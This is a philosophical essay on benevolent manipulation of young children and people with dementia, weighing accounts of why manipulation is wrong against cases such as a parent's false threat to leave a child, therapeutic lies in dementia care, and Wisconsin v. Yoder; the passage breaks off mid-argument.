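# Benevolent manipulation of children and people with dementia

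## What manipulation is and why it is thought wrong

Benevolent manipulation is manipulation meant to benefit the person manipulated. Adults do it to one another, for instance when they cheer up a gloomy friend by steering the conversation towards pleasant things. It raises special questions when the person manipulated is a child or has dementia, because a child's ability to run her own life is still developing, and in dementia that ability is fading.

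A four-year-old refuses to leave a playground. Her father has asked twice, explained that supper is waiting and allowed one more go on the slide. Now he says he is going home without her and walks towards the gate. He does not intend to leave her there, but she runs after him.

An 86-year-old widow with dementia asks her carer where her husband is. He died nine years ago. On earlier evenings the carer told her so, and each time she wept as if hearing it for the first time, then forgot and asked again. Tonight the carer says he is still at work, and she nods and eats her supper.

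The father has told an instrumental lie, which gets a child to behave in a certain way. The carer has told a therapeutic lie (some carers prefer "therapeutic fib"), which prevents or relieves distress in a person with dementia. Many people would excuse both, partly because they avoid harm. Emma Levine, in *Community standards of deception*, found that people judge deception ethical, and want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. That excuse also applies to lies told to competent adults.

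Another excuse applies only to some targets. *Deception in Dementia Care*, a teaching case from the National High School Ethics Bowl, presents the usual analogy that lying to young children can be acceptable because they cannot yet decide what is best for them, so lying to people whose capacities dementia has impaired can be acceptable too. Opponents in the same case answer that patients who hear contradictory stories will no longer know whom to trust. Still, a flat ban on lying is hard to keep when caring for the sick. Immanuel Kant, the philosopher most associated with such a ban, had dementia late in life, and *Caring by Lying* observes that the people who loved him could hardly have met his standard while looking after him.

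Whether the analogy with childhood excuses manipulation depends on why manipulation is wrong. If it is wrong because it injures something that small children and people with advanced dementia lack, the excuse is a good one. If it is wrong for another reason, their condition may be irrelevant.

### Getting round reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three rough families.

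On one view, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. The standard example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone want a Coke without their noticing the message. Hardly any everyday influence works like that, so defenders of the view have broadened it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which covers much more but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, since these are not hidden. If the view is broadened further to include any non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation. Massimo Renzo has a better suggestion, that manipulators exploit the target's reasoning rather than bypass it. This fits the playground case rather well, because the girl draws a sensible conclusion from what her father said, and he is counting on her to draw it.

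Noggle's trickery account, set out in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), describes people as having three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts and direct attention to what is important. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers away from what the manipulator himself considers their ideal settings. Iago does this to Othello with almost no outright lies, relying instead on hints, a misplaced handkerchief and Othello's jealousy.

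On this account, the influencer's intention determines whether an influence is manipulative. A mother who describes a burn in vivid detail to make her son as wary of the stove as she thinks he should be does not manipulate him, even if she uses little argument. The father at the playground does manipulate his daughter, despite his good motive, because he wants her to believe something he knows is false and to feel a fear he knows is groundless.

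Not all manipulation involves trickery. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives the example of a husband who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." She need not believe anything false, but he is pressuring her, and on the pressure account that is enough to make it manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early medical example in 1986, in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient, intimidated, takes it. On such accounts, manipulation lies on a scale between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most.

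Klenk would replace all this with a single idea, negligence. On his view, manipulators pick a method because it works and do not care whether it shows the target any reasons. His account is partly meant to cover well-meaning influence. For example, a school cafeteria manager who puts the salad at the front wants pupils to eat it, without wanting them to form a faulty belief.

The simplest solution is to combine these accounts and define manipulation as influence that works by trickery, pressure or bypassing a person's reasoning, rather than by offering good reasons. This definition is inelegant and doesn't explain why such different things share a name, but it is adequate for judging cases. Anne Barnhill, whom Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has argued that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence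 that people object to and asking whether it is objectionable.

Persuasion, coercion, lying and deception are related to manipulation but differ from one another. Persuasion means offering reasons that the speaker believes are good, such as "supper is waiting" when it is. Coercion leaves someone no alternative to compliance that a reasonable person could be expected to choose. Carrying the girl out under one arm would be simple force. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to be believed. Deception is broader and includes any means of intentionally causing a false belief. A carer who lays a place at the table for the dead husband may deceive the widow without saying a word. Lies and other deceptions are manipulation on the trickery account, but a sulking adult can manipulate a friend without deceiving anybody.

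In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein suggests understanding manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. If a target has very little of that capacity, it is unclear whether anyone can manipulate her at all, yet most people would say that the father plainly did.

### Explanations of the wrong

Manipulation often hurts its targets, and that counts against it. But harm does not fully explain why manipulation is wrong. If it did, manipulation that benefits its target would not be wrong in any respect, and few people can believe that about competent adults. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a subtler argument from welfare, which is that manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with the choices of outsiders. Those people are likely to have "epistemic advantages" because they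 know things about their own lives that outsiders do not. This is a good argument against manipulating adults, but it is noticeably weaker for a four-year-old, who does not know more than her father about what she needs.

The more common explanation appeals to autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasoning. A manipulated choice seems to belong partly to somebody else. But manipulation can leave a person more autonomous than she was before. Noggle's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because a friend manipulates her. A defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that the friend damages her autonomy for the moment but protects it in the long run. This would explain why the manipulation seems justified but worse than helping her honestly. Parents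 could defend many of the tricks they use on their children in a similar way.

Sarah Buss, in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), doubts that autonomy has much to do with it. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out her argument in three steps:

1. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
2. Deception does not prevent her from making such a choice.
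3. So deception does not undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

Buss adds that an autonomous person would not want a life free of manipulation anyway, since cultivating romantic love involves a good deal of it. Applied to the playground case, her argument has the strange implication that the father's lie does not reduce the girl's autonomy. Given what he said, she sees running after him as justified, and she runs, so by the first premise she is acting autonomously.

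Martin and Strudler reject that premise. They imagine a man whose brain is kept in a vat by scientists and who believes he chooses pancakes for breakfast each morning. He has reasons he finds good, but there are no pancakes and he has no mouth, so it is hard to call his choice autonomous. They conclude that the deeper a person's factual error, the less her choice expresses her preferences, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble, like Columbus's when he sailed for India. They also argue that someone who believes another person on trust gives that person partial control over her decision, which a deceiver abuses.

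This seems right for grave deceptions, but it is less clear how far it applies to small ones. Some philosophers deny that error matters to autonomy at all. James Stacey Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that neither false beliefs nor ignorance compromise a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions, including medical ones.

Martin and Strudler accept that some deceptions wrong nobody. In one case, a soldier is coming home and wants to surprise her husband, so a friend invents a reason for him to come to the airport. They think the friend does not wrong him because she acts for his sake, gives him a good that only deception could bring, and does not see herself as correcting for some defect in him. The father and the carer would need a different excuse, because each of them lies on the assumption that the target cannot manage with the truth.

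Other philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of the attitude behind it. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and does not care whether they justify anything. Noggle holds that every rational agent, as such, has the goals of having true beliefs, reasoning from relevant facts and acting on the result, and that fitting emotions are close to the heart of moral agency. Anyone who tries to thwart these goals, on this view, treats the target as less than a person. Renzo argues that a benevolent manipulator still imposes an end on someone else, even when that end is the other person's happiness. Noggle concedes in a footnote that the fact that an act degrades someone always counts against it, but not always decisively, and that benevolent manipulation may sometimes be the only way to get a person into a better state.

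Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, rejects this whole line of argument. He points out that people often show respect by being polite and by protecting one another's privacy, and that both can require manipulation. This is a fair objection to the claim that manipulation always disrespects its target, but it does less to show that lying to a frightened or grieving person is like being polite to her.

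Patricia Greenspan's *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003) focuses on the relationship between the manipulator and the person manipulated. Everyone is swayed by other people's reactions, usually without thinking about it, and a manipulator takes unfair advantage of this. Greenspan compares manipulation to price-fixing because the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over the terms of their relationship, and so betrays trust. Those terms vary between relationships, so what breaches them varies too. A teacher who hides her doubts about her subject to enthuse beginners acts within the caretaking authority of her role. Greenspan suggests calling this "maternalism" because it resembles child care. She illustrates the limits of this authority by imagining a crew that mutinies while Ulysses is tied to the mast to withstand the sirens.

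This explanation fits parents and carers most naturally, because it takes into account what their roles allow. But it doesn't fully cover them, because neither the girl nor, as far as anyone knows, the widow ever gave anyone permission to trick her, and Greenspan leaves open what authority a third party could grant on their behalf.

Sophie Gibert goes furthest, arguing in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) that manipulation is never wrong merely as manipulation. When it is wrong, the manipulator has infringed some other right the target has against interference. She supports this with cases in which one person worsens another's reasoning but, she thinks, does nothing wrong. Parmer retells several in *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024). In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a tie. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent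 for playing safe, and the opponent starts taking bad risks.

Parmer answers that the morality of such tactics is itself in dispute. Even if they are permissible, the conventions of competitive activities can explain why, and manipulation can still be wrong by default, meaning wrong unless something special justifies it. Parmer also complains that Gibert has no general theory of the rights she relies on. In one of Gibert's test cases, Molly wants Tom for herself, so she tells him, truthfully, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. She intends Tom, who is not tall, to conclude wrongly that Sue is not interested. To explain why this is wrong, Gibert appeals to a right not to be misled, which Parmer finds ad hoc. The complaint matters a great deal for benevolent lies. If small children and people with dementia have this right, both the father and the carer infringed it. If they do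 not, Gibert's view does not explain why.

### Outweighed or defeated

Even if the father and the carer both did the right thing, it is still an open question whether their lies had something wrong with them that other reasons outweighed, or nothing wrong with them at all.

Philosophers call an act pro tanto wrong when it is wrong as far as it goes, though other reasons may outweigh the wrong. A presumption against an act is different, because the right circumstances can defeat it and leave nothing wrong with the act. For example, a doctor who breaks a promise to have lunch with a friend in order to treat an accident victim acts rightly but still owes the friend a word of regret, because her promise counted even though treating the victim mattered more. If the friend had released her from the promise that morning, she would have nothing to regret. Parmer calls the first kind of case an exception,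 in which the reason against the act is outweighed, and the second an exemption, in which that reason is undercut.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle gives one example in which the wrong of manipulation may be outweighed and another in which there is no wrong to outweigh. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden may be justified, but if the wrong was only outweighed, he should have used an honest method had one been available. By contrast, nobody thinks a football player who misdirects a defender should have looked for a more honest way past him. Marcia Baron's view allows for both cases. She holds that there is always a presumption against manipulation, that circumstances sometimes defeat it, and that where they do not, the remaining wrong can still be outweighed. Shlomo Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*,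 denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong. He finds no wrong-making feature present in every case, and he values manipulation as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another.

If the wrong of lying to the widow is merely outweighed, her carer has a reason every evening to look for an honest way of calming her, even though the lie works, and has something to regret after lying. If the presumption against lying is defeated, the carer has no initial reason to prefer an honest answer to a dishonest one and may use whichever is kinder.

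One possible test of whether manipulation wrongs someone is whether anyone owes them an apology afterwards. Gibert applies this test to a negotiator who gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. She says nobody owes him an apology, so the negotiator did him no wrong of any kind. Parmer replies that nobody owes the hostage-taker an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is ordinarily a serious wrong. He forfeited his complaint by taking hostages. But a child on a slide or a widow at supper has forfeited nothing. If they have no complaint, that must be because of their capacities or their relationship to the person who lied.

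### What little autonomy would change

The explanations lead to different expectations about targets who have little autonomy. Below is a rough version of each expectation, not yet tested against cases.

| Source of the wrong | What seems to follow when the target has little autonomy |
|---|---|
| Harm | Low autonomy makes no difference in itself, so a trick that does the target good and no harm is not wrong. |
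| Damage to autonomy | There is less to damage and therefore less wrong, unless the trick stunts autonomy that is still growing. |
| Disrespect for a rational agent (Noggle) | The wrong shrinks along with the agency that calls for respect, but a manipulator can still slight whatever agency remains. |
| Breach of a relationship's terms (Greenspan) | A parent or carer may do some things that a stranger may not, while betraying a dependent person's trust remains wrong. |
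| Infringement of some other right (Gibert) | Nothing follows until someone establishes which rights against interference the target holds. |
| Something other than autonomy (Buss) | Lack of autonomy cannot by itself excuse the manipulator. |

"Little autonomy" is imprecise, and philosophers disagree about whether a person's claim against being manipulated strengthens gradually with autonomy or applies in full once autonomy reaches some minimum level. Doctors and courts use a narrower concept, decision-making capacity, which means the abilities a person needs to make a particular decision for herself. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales to people aged sixteen and over, an assessor asks whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision.

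A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision, not for all decisions at once. The widow may be unable to weigh whether to sell her house but able to decide whether she wants a bath. Capacity also fluctuates. An infection or a bad night can remove it temporarily, and she may be able to make a decision in the morning that she cannot make in the evening. Capacity grows unevenly in children and usually declines in people with dementia.

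Capacity is different from autonomy. The girl has barely begun to form the values by which she will run her life, while the widow has had hers for decades and may have lost mainly the means of acting on them. A finding about capacity also doesn't settle every question a carer might have. The girl had to decide whether to stay or go, but the widow was not deciding anything when she asked where her husband was. An assessment that she cannot manage her money leaves open whether she is owed a true answer.

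## A parent's false threat to leave a child behind

When the father says he is going home without her, the girl at the playground believes she is about to be left alone. Her fear is reasonable, because a four-year-old alone in a park at suppertime would not be safe. She also thinks she is now choosing between the slide and her father, rather than between the slide and her supper.

The threat counts as manipulation on the pressure account, and also on Renzo's and Noggle's. If her father meant what he said, he would be coercing her, because nobody could expect a small child to choose to be left behind. He doesn't mean it, but she believes him, so the pressure on her is the same, much as a toy gun frightens a cashier who thinks it is real.

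Klenk's account is harder to apply. Klenk holds that manipulators do not care whether their method shows the target any reasons, but the father gave honest reasons first and turned to the threat only when they failed. Still, he chose the threat because it would work, and the only reason it gives her is one he made up, so it probably counts as manipulation.

Many of the lies parents tell to get their way are about food or money, like the claim that the sweets have run out. But a father who falsely threatens to leave his daughter behind misleads her about whether he will look after her.

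### How common the threat is

Gail Heyman, Diem Luu and Kang Lee coined the term "parenting by lying" in 2009, after two studies of American students and parents. Callender (2009) describes some of the lies they heard about in *Lies my parents told me*. One mother told her son that unfinished food would give him pimples all over his face. Another family invented a "paci-fairy" who collected a girl's pacifiers for children who needed them. Dye (2009), in *Is There a Little Pinocchio in All of Us?*, reports that 74% of the parents said they taught their children that lying is unacceptable and 78% admitted lying to them. The parents who promoted honesty most strongly were no less likely to lie.

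The threat to leave was the most common lie in a later comparison of two countries. In *Instrumental Lying by Parents in the U.S. and China*, Heyman, Hsu and colleagues (2013) asked 114 American and 85 Chinese parents whether they had ever told their own children anything like each of sixteen instrumental lies. The lies concerned eating, leaving or staying, misbehaviour, and spending money. Among the American parents, 84% said they had told at least one of the lies or something similar, compared with 98% of the Chinese parents.

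| What the parent falsely says | US parents | Chinese parents |
|---|---|---|
| I will leave you here alone if you don't come now | 67.5% | 77.9% |
| There is no more candy in the house | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| A kidnapper will take you if you don't follow me | 17.5% | 67.4% |
| I will call the police if you don't behave | 13.4% | 47.7% |

Parents in both countries told instrumental lies but tended to disapprove of them. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), American parents rated these lies 2.0 on average and Chinese parents 2.3, though parents who told more kinds of lie disapproved less. One American parent called most of these lies last resorts, told "out of despair". Another parent was more relaxed and would lie about what a shop sold because it saved time and anxiety and hurt nobody.

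These figures do not measure how often parents lie, because a parent who made the threat once counts the same as one who makes it every week. Setoh, Low and Heyman (2024), in *Parenting by Lying*, cite an American survey in which 90% of young adults said their parents had lied to them but only 5% said their parents lied often. The difference between the two countries is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers recruited mainly through schools, and the American group had more mothers and more graduates. It still seems safe to say that the threat is common in both countries.

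### What such lies do to children

The best evidence that an adult's lie changes a child's behaviour comes from an experiment in *Follow the liar* (Hays and Carver, 2014), which tested 186 children aged three to seven. An experimenter told about half of them that there was a huge bowl of candy in the next room, then quickly admitted she had lied to get them to come and play a game. She invited the others to play without lying to them.

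UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* describes the game, in which children identified unseen toys by their sounds. Most were easy, but one sound was Beethoven's "Für Elise", which belongs to no well-known toy. The experimenter then asked the child not to peek and left the room for 90 seconds, while a camera recorded whether the child did. When she returned, she asked the child to tell the truth about it.

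Among the five- to seven-year-olds, about 60% of those who had not been lied to peeked, compared with nearly 80% of those who had. The New Republic's *Lying to Your Kids—Even for Good Reasons—Will Turn Them Into Liars* reports that 88% of the peekers who had been lied to denied peeking, compared with 65% of the other peekers. Multiplying these rates gives roughly four in ten children who both peeked and lied without the candy story, and seven in ten with it.

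Three- and four-year-olds behaved the same whether or not the experimenter had lied. Science News' *Telling kids lies may teach them to lie* suggests that they may not have recognised the lie, or may have thought it was a mistake. The girl at the playground is four, so the experiment gives no reason to think her father's threat will make her less honest this year. But she will soon be five, and parents who find that the threat works are likely to use it again.

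It is also unclear how far the result applies to parents, because the liar was a stranger who owned up almost at once, and the lie was about candy, not abandonment. Hays and Carver could not tell whether the older children were copying the adult or had decided they did not owe a liar the truth. If they were copying, it may matter whether they see the liar benefit. In a later experiment, *Learning through observing*, most children lied about peeking at an answer, but fewer did so if they had seen an adult tell the truth and benefit, or lie and suffer for it. When a father's false threat gets him home on time, a daughter old enough to see through it sees him lie and benefit.

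Evidence about parents comes mostly from surveys. In *Parenting by lying and children's lying to parents*, Low, Kyeong and Setoh (2024) surveyed 564 pairs of parents and children aged eleven or twelve in Singapore. Parent and child separately reported to what extent the parent had told sixteen instrumental lies and four white lies, such as "Good job!" after a poor effort, and how often the child lied to the parent. Children who reported more instrumental lies from their parents also reported lying to them more, with a correlation of 0.34 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Whether the children had believed their parents' lies made no difference.

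Part of this correlation may only reflect how children answer questionnaires, since a child who readily admits to lying may also readily accuse others of it. The correlation falls to 0.16, but doesn't disappear, when children's reports of their parents' lying are compared with parents' reports of their children's lying. In a subset of 311 families, the link between instrumental lies and children's lying remained after the researchers controlled for shouting, physical punishment and penalties without explanation.

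The white-lie results contradict each other. In the children's reports of their own lying, parents' white lies were associated with more lying only among children who doubted or half-believed the white lies. In the parents' reports, the association appeared only among children who believed or half-believed them. The university's announcement, which ran as Medical Xpress' *Parenting by lying linked to more lie-telling in children* (2024), gives the first result and omits the second. It would be unwise to conclude anything about white lies from this study.

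Other researchers have asked adults about the lies their parents told them as children. For *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood*, Santos, Zanette and colleagues (2017) gave questionnaires to 50 female undergraduates. Those who remembered more kinds of parental lie told their parents more lies as adults, though this accounted for only 8% of the variation between them. They also had more antisocial personality problems, such as cheating and lack of guilt. A larger survey of young men and women in Singapore, whose 377 responses appear in *Dataset on childhood exposure to parenting by lying*, included a question about the threat to leave. PsyPost reported that people in this survey who recalled more lies were also more likely to lie to their parents.

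None of these surveys shows that the parents' lies caused anything. A defiant child may drive her parents to lie, and may also lie often herself however her parents behave. Setoh and colleagues point out that the harm may come from another trait of the parents, such as poor self-control, and that lying may only be a sign of it. Adults who are unhappy now may remember their childhoods more negatively, and all adults can report only the lies they eventually recognized.

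The scoring also makes it hard to learn about the threat to leave in particular. Santos and colleagues gave one point for each category in which a woman remembered at least one lie, so a woman whose mother threatened every week to abandon her got the same point as a woman who was once told that her father was at a business meeting when he was out having fun. Heyman and colleagues plausibly suggest that the threat makes children more afraid of abandonment, but totals like these cannot show whether it does.

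Roza, Lucieer and colleagues (2024), in *Parental lying to children*, reviewed 23 studies and found that researchers had mostly looked for problems, which helps explain why most of their findings were negative. The reviewers call for experiments and for studies that follow children over time. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that frequent instrumental lying makes parents and children less honest with each other, but there is little reason to fear that a single threat to leave a child at a playground does lasting harm.

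### Whether the father may say it

If the harm from a single threat is small or unknown, the father does not need a very strong defence to justify that harm. The strongest defence he could have is that his daughter was in danger. Suppose a thunderstorm is close and the slide is metal. He could give her his true reasons for leaving, but they would mean little to her, and the storm would arrive before she understood lightning. As an adult she will presumably be glad that he got her away.

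In Tenejapa, a Mayan farming community in southern Mexico, parents falsely warned children about rabid animals to stop them wandering off the farm. The anthropologist who observed the community reported that parents saw nothing wrong with lying to children, because they expected everyone to lie at times. Setoh and colleagues describe research elsewhere in which parents approved less of lying to prevent risky behaviour as children got older, because they wanted the children to learn to make such decisions themselves.

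The defence is much weaker on an ordinary evening. A four-year-old can understand "Supper is waiting" as a reason to leave, and the girl did, but she preferred the slide. Her father therefore cannot say that he had no usable reasons to offer. It is also not obvious that she will later endorse the threat. She may be glad that she had regular suppers and still wish that he had picked her up instead of frightening her.

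Being her parent does give him some authority that other adults lack. The philosopher Schroeder holds that paternalism, when it is wrong, is wrong because it involves treating someone as a parent would without being their parent. That objection doesn't apply to the father, who may decide when his daughter goes home. But the right to decide when she leaves doesn't automatically include the right to lie to her about it. Greenspan's account of manipulation as a betrayal of the terms of a relationship helps explain the problem with his lie. The girl trusts her father to look after her, and he gets his way by pretending that he might stop. A lie about pimples also relies on a child's trust, but it doesn't put the relationship itself in doubt.

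Another objection concerns what the girl fails to learn. In Live Science's *Parents Lie to Children Surprisingly Often*, Victoria Talwar of McGill University says that children whose parents constantly lie to make them do things "have never learned why they should do" them. Santos and colleagues similarly suggest that parents who lie may miss chances to teach children how to solve problems and settle conflicts. This is the autonomy explanation's strongest objection to benevolent lies to children. A four-year-old has little autonomy for her father to damage, but she is supposed to acquire more, and she does so partly by arguing about things like slides and suppers. If he lies habitually, she could miss many of these lessons rather than one.

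*The Duty Against Paternalism* goes further and argues that a choice can deserve protection even if it isn't rational. On this view, only rational creatures can be autonomous, but children and even animals can be free, and their freedom is worth protecting even when they choose badly. Taken strictly, this view seems to forbid carrying the girl home as well as lying to her, which is very hard to accept. It is more plausible to claim only that her father should give some weight to her wish to stay, even if she has no good reason for it.

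The threat may also serve the father more than his daughter. Heyman told Callender that parents who are trying to get through the day are not always focused on the long-term consequences for their children. That is understandable, but a tired father can easily persuade himself that what suits him is also best for his daughter, and she is in no position to correct him.

A parent who makes this threat will often want to say afterwards, "You know I would never really leave you." It would be odd to feel that need if there were nothing wrong with the lie. In *Lying Discrepancies in Parenting*, a survey of 348 parents of five- to twelve-year-olds, 96.6% showed some mismatch between what they believed about lying, what they did and what they taught. Depending on the question, between a quarter and a half felt bad about the mismatch. This suggests that many parents see such lies as wrongs that other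 reasons can outweigh, though guilt doesn't prove wrongdoing and these parents were reacting to the mismatch and not only to the lie.

### Making up for what a child lacks

A distinction drawn by Brian Carey helps to explain how the storm and the supper differ. Paternalism means influencing someone for their own good because one doubts they will act well unaided. *Children and the Limits of Paternalism* (Carey, 2017) argues that it can be objectionable even when the target is a child, and distinguishes two kinds.

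Compensatory paternalism makes up for a capacity the child lacks. When a mother grips her toddler's hand at the kerb, she judges the traffic for him because he can't yet do so himself. Non-compensatory paternalism also aims at the child's good, but doesn't make up for a missing capacity. Stories about Santa Claus are a likely example, since children enjoy them but would come to no harm without them. Carey argues that compensatory paternalism towards children is usually permissible. Non-compensatory paternalism is much harder to justify, and is sometimes wrong even towards children.

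We can apply this to the playground by asking what the girl would do if she kept her own wishes but had an adult's understanding. If a storm is coming, she would leave. Her father's lie is then compensatory, because it gets her to do what she would do if she knew about lightning. This shows that he may get her off the slide, but not yet that he may lie to do it, since carrying her would make up for her ignorance equally well. The lie is easier to defend if he is holding a baby and cannot carry her too.

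Now suppose there is no storm and he wants to be home before a football match starts. He is using her trust in him for his own ends, not acting for her good, so the lie is not paternalism of either kind. Neither her age nor his being her father makes that any better. He may tell himself that an early supper will benefit her, and it may, but that would make the lie non-compensatory paternalism at best. It is hard to see what incapacity the lie makes up for, since an adult who knew all about suppers might still want ten more minutes on a slide.

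Many real evenings fall between these two. An overtired child cannot foresee that she will be miserable by seven o'clock, and a father who hurries her home is making up for her lack of foresight, even if he also saves himself half an hour. But he benefits whichever description is true, so he is a poor judge of which one it is. He could ask himself whether he would still tell the lie if he had the whole evening free.

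### A true warning and an honest offer

To get her home, the father could instead say, "If you aren't off the slide when I get to ten, I'll carry you." This puts pressure on her, and she may cry just as loudly. But he means it, so she knows what will happen if she stays and can decide whether to walk. On Noggle's account, he is not manipulating her unless he is trying to make her more afraid of being carried than she has reason to be.

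The difference is clearest if she refuses. A father who has given a true warning carries her home, and she has good reason to believe him next time. A father who has made the false threat must either turn round at the gate, which teaches her that he does not mean what he says, or walk out of sight and frighten her badly. Some true warnings would still be worse than the lie, such as "I'll hit you if you don't come."

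He could also offer her something, such as the choice of tonight's story if she comes now. This involves no falsehood or fear. It may still be paternalistic, since Schroeder counts offering rewards as one way of treating someone paternalistically, and the father makes this offer because he doubts that she will come for the sake of supper. Talwar's worry also applies, because a girl who comes for the story has not learned why people go home for supper. But she has weighed two real options, which gives her more practice in choosing than the threat does.

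Peipei Setoh, who led the Singapore research, recommends gentler methods in The Bump, such as acknowledging the child's feelings, telling her what to expect, offering choices and solving the problem together. These take time and will sometimes fail. A parent might then do better to race the child to the gate, which avoids the argument.

An offer is honest only if the parent intends to keep it. In the survey by Heyman and colleagues, 47.8% of American parents and 61.6% of Chinese parents had promised to come back and buy toys another time without intending to. A father who gets his daughter off the slide by promising her an ice cream he won't buy spares her the fear of being left behind, but he still tells her an instrumental lie, and she is likely to find out as soon as they pass the shop.

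## A child raised in the parents' religion

Three fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen, and state law required them to attend until sixteen. The fathers, two of them Old Order Amish and one a Conservative Amish Mennonite, believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. The county court fined them $5 each. Wisconsin's supreme court reversed the convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), giving the parents the right to end their children's schooling early.

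The Amish hold that salvation requires life in a church community set apart from the world. They accept elementary school because a farmer has to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They object to high school because it emphasizes competition and worldly success just when their children should be learning farm work and preparing for adult baptism. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the community. The justices decided that one or two more years of school mattered too little to justify such a burden on religion. They added that secular reasons, such as Thoreau's for retreating to Walden Pond, would not have been enough.

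Wisconsin also feared that some parents would use the exemption to deprive their children of an intelligent choice between Amish life and the outside world. The majority replied that if the state "saved" a child by requiring two more years of school, it would itself largely decide her religious future. The majority was only half right, because although teachers influence children, a girl who goes to high school and comes home every evening to Amish parents hears from both sides.

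Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He agreed with the ruling for Frieda's father because she had testified that her religion was the only reason she had left school, but nobody had asked Barbara or Vernon for their views. Douglas thought that a court should hear from a child mature enough to have her own view before exempting her parents, since she might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. The majority answered that the children were not parties to the case and that the state had never claimed they wanted to stay at school.

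Asking the children seems obviously better than not asking them, but Amish adults had spent fifteen years raising Frieda to believe what she told the court. That makes it hard to know how far her answer supports what they did, though it doesn't make it insincere or wrong.

### Why later approval proves little

Suppose a father holds up two coats and asks his toddler which one she wants, so that she doesn't notice she can't go without one. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, counts a similar trick with two sets of clothes as morally acceptable manipulation. When the girl is twenty, she can judge the trick for herself. She will probably approve, and her approval will count in the trick's favor because it did not give her the wish to be warm.

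A woman who is glad at thirty that her parents raised her Amish is judging her upbringing by values it gave her. She might have been equally glad if they had raised her as a Catholic or an atheist. Parents who kept every rival idea away from their children could most reliably expect their approval, so if later approval justified an upbringing, it would best justify the upbringings that left the child least able to disapprove.

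Later rejection is somewhat better evidence, because it comes in spite of the upbringing. Douglas cited a 30% loss of members at one Pennsylvania church and reports of losses up to 50% elsewhere. These figures suggest that many Amish children kept the ability to leave. They are weak evidence about those who stayed, some of whom had presumably weighed the alternatives while others could not imagine any.

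Frieda's convictions were still hers to live by, however she came to have them. A court could respect them without concluding that her parents were right to instil them.

It is also unclear whether parents like hers manipulate their children. The father at the playground told an instrumental lie, but most religious parents believe what they teach. On Noggle's trickery account, a parent who believes the catechism does not manipulate a child by drilling her in it. On accounts that stress pressure or bypassing a person's reasoning, the drilling may well be manipulation. If sincere parents can still wrong a child by shaping her values, the trickery account cannot explain how.

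### The right to an open future

The best-known explanation comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". Adults have rights, such as the right to choose a religion, that a small child cannot yet use. Feinberg argued that others must hold these rights in trust for her until she can. Someone can violate such a right before she can use it. For example, cutting off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate its future right to walk down the pavement, even though the baby cannot walk yet.

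Feinberg was not consistent about how open the future has to be. In some passages he wanted children to grow up with as many options as possible, but in others he objected only to closing "certain key options". The weaker standard requires parents to leave a child a reasonable range of lives and the ability to choose among them. The Amish fathers clearly fail the stronger standard. Whether they fail the weaker one depends on how well eight years of school prepare a child for other lives. Justice Byron White, who joined the majority, found the question close, since some Amish children might want to be nuclear physicists or ballet dancers. But he was not persuaded that leaving school after eighth grade would make them unable to learn new academic skills later.

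In *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003), Claudia Mills argued that parents cannot achieve the maximal ideal, because whatever they do for a child closes some paths as it opens others. She also argued that they should not want to achieve it, because a child who samples everything may come to know nothing well. The Amish case illustrates both points. High school opens the way to physics, but a girl who spends her adolescence there may lose the chance to become the kind of Amish farmer her mother is. Ordinary society offers more options than an Amish settlement, but it does not offer all the Amish ones.

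*Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, a reply to Mills by Mianna Lotz, defends a modest version of this right. She argues that parents must help to provide "a range of feasible and valuable options" and develop the child's capacity for critical reflection. This version withstands Mills's objections fairly well, since a parent can do both while immersing a child deeply in one way of life.

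Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), attacks the derivation of the right. He reconstructs Feinberg's reasoning roughly as follows:

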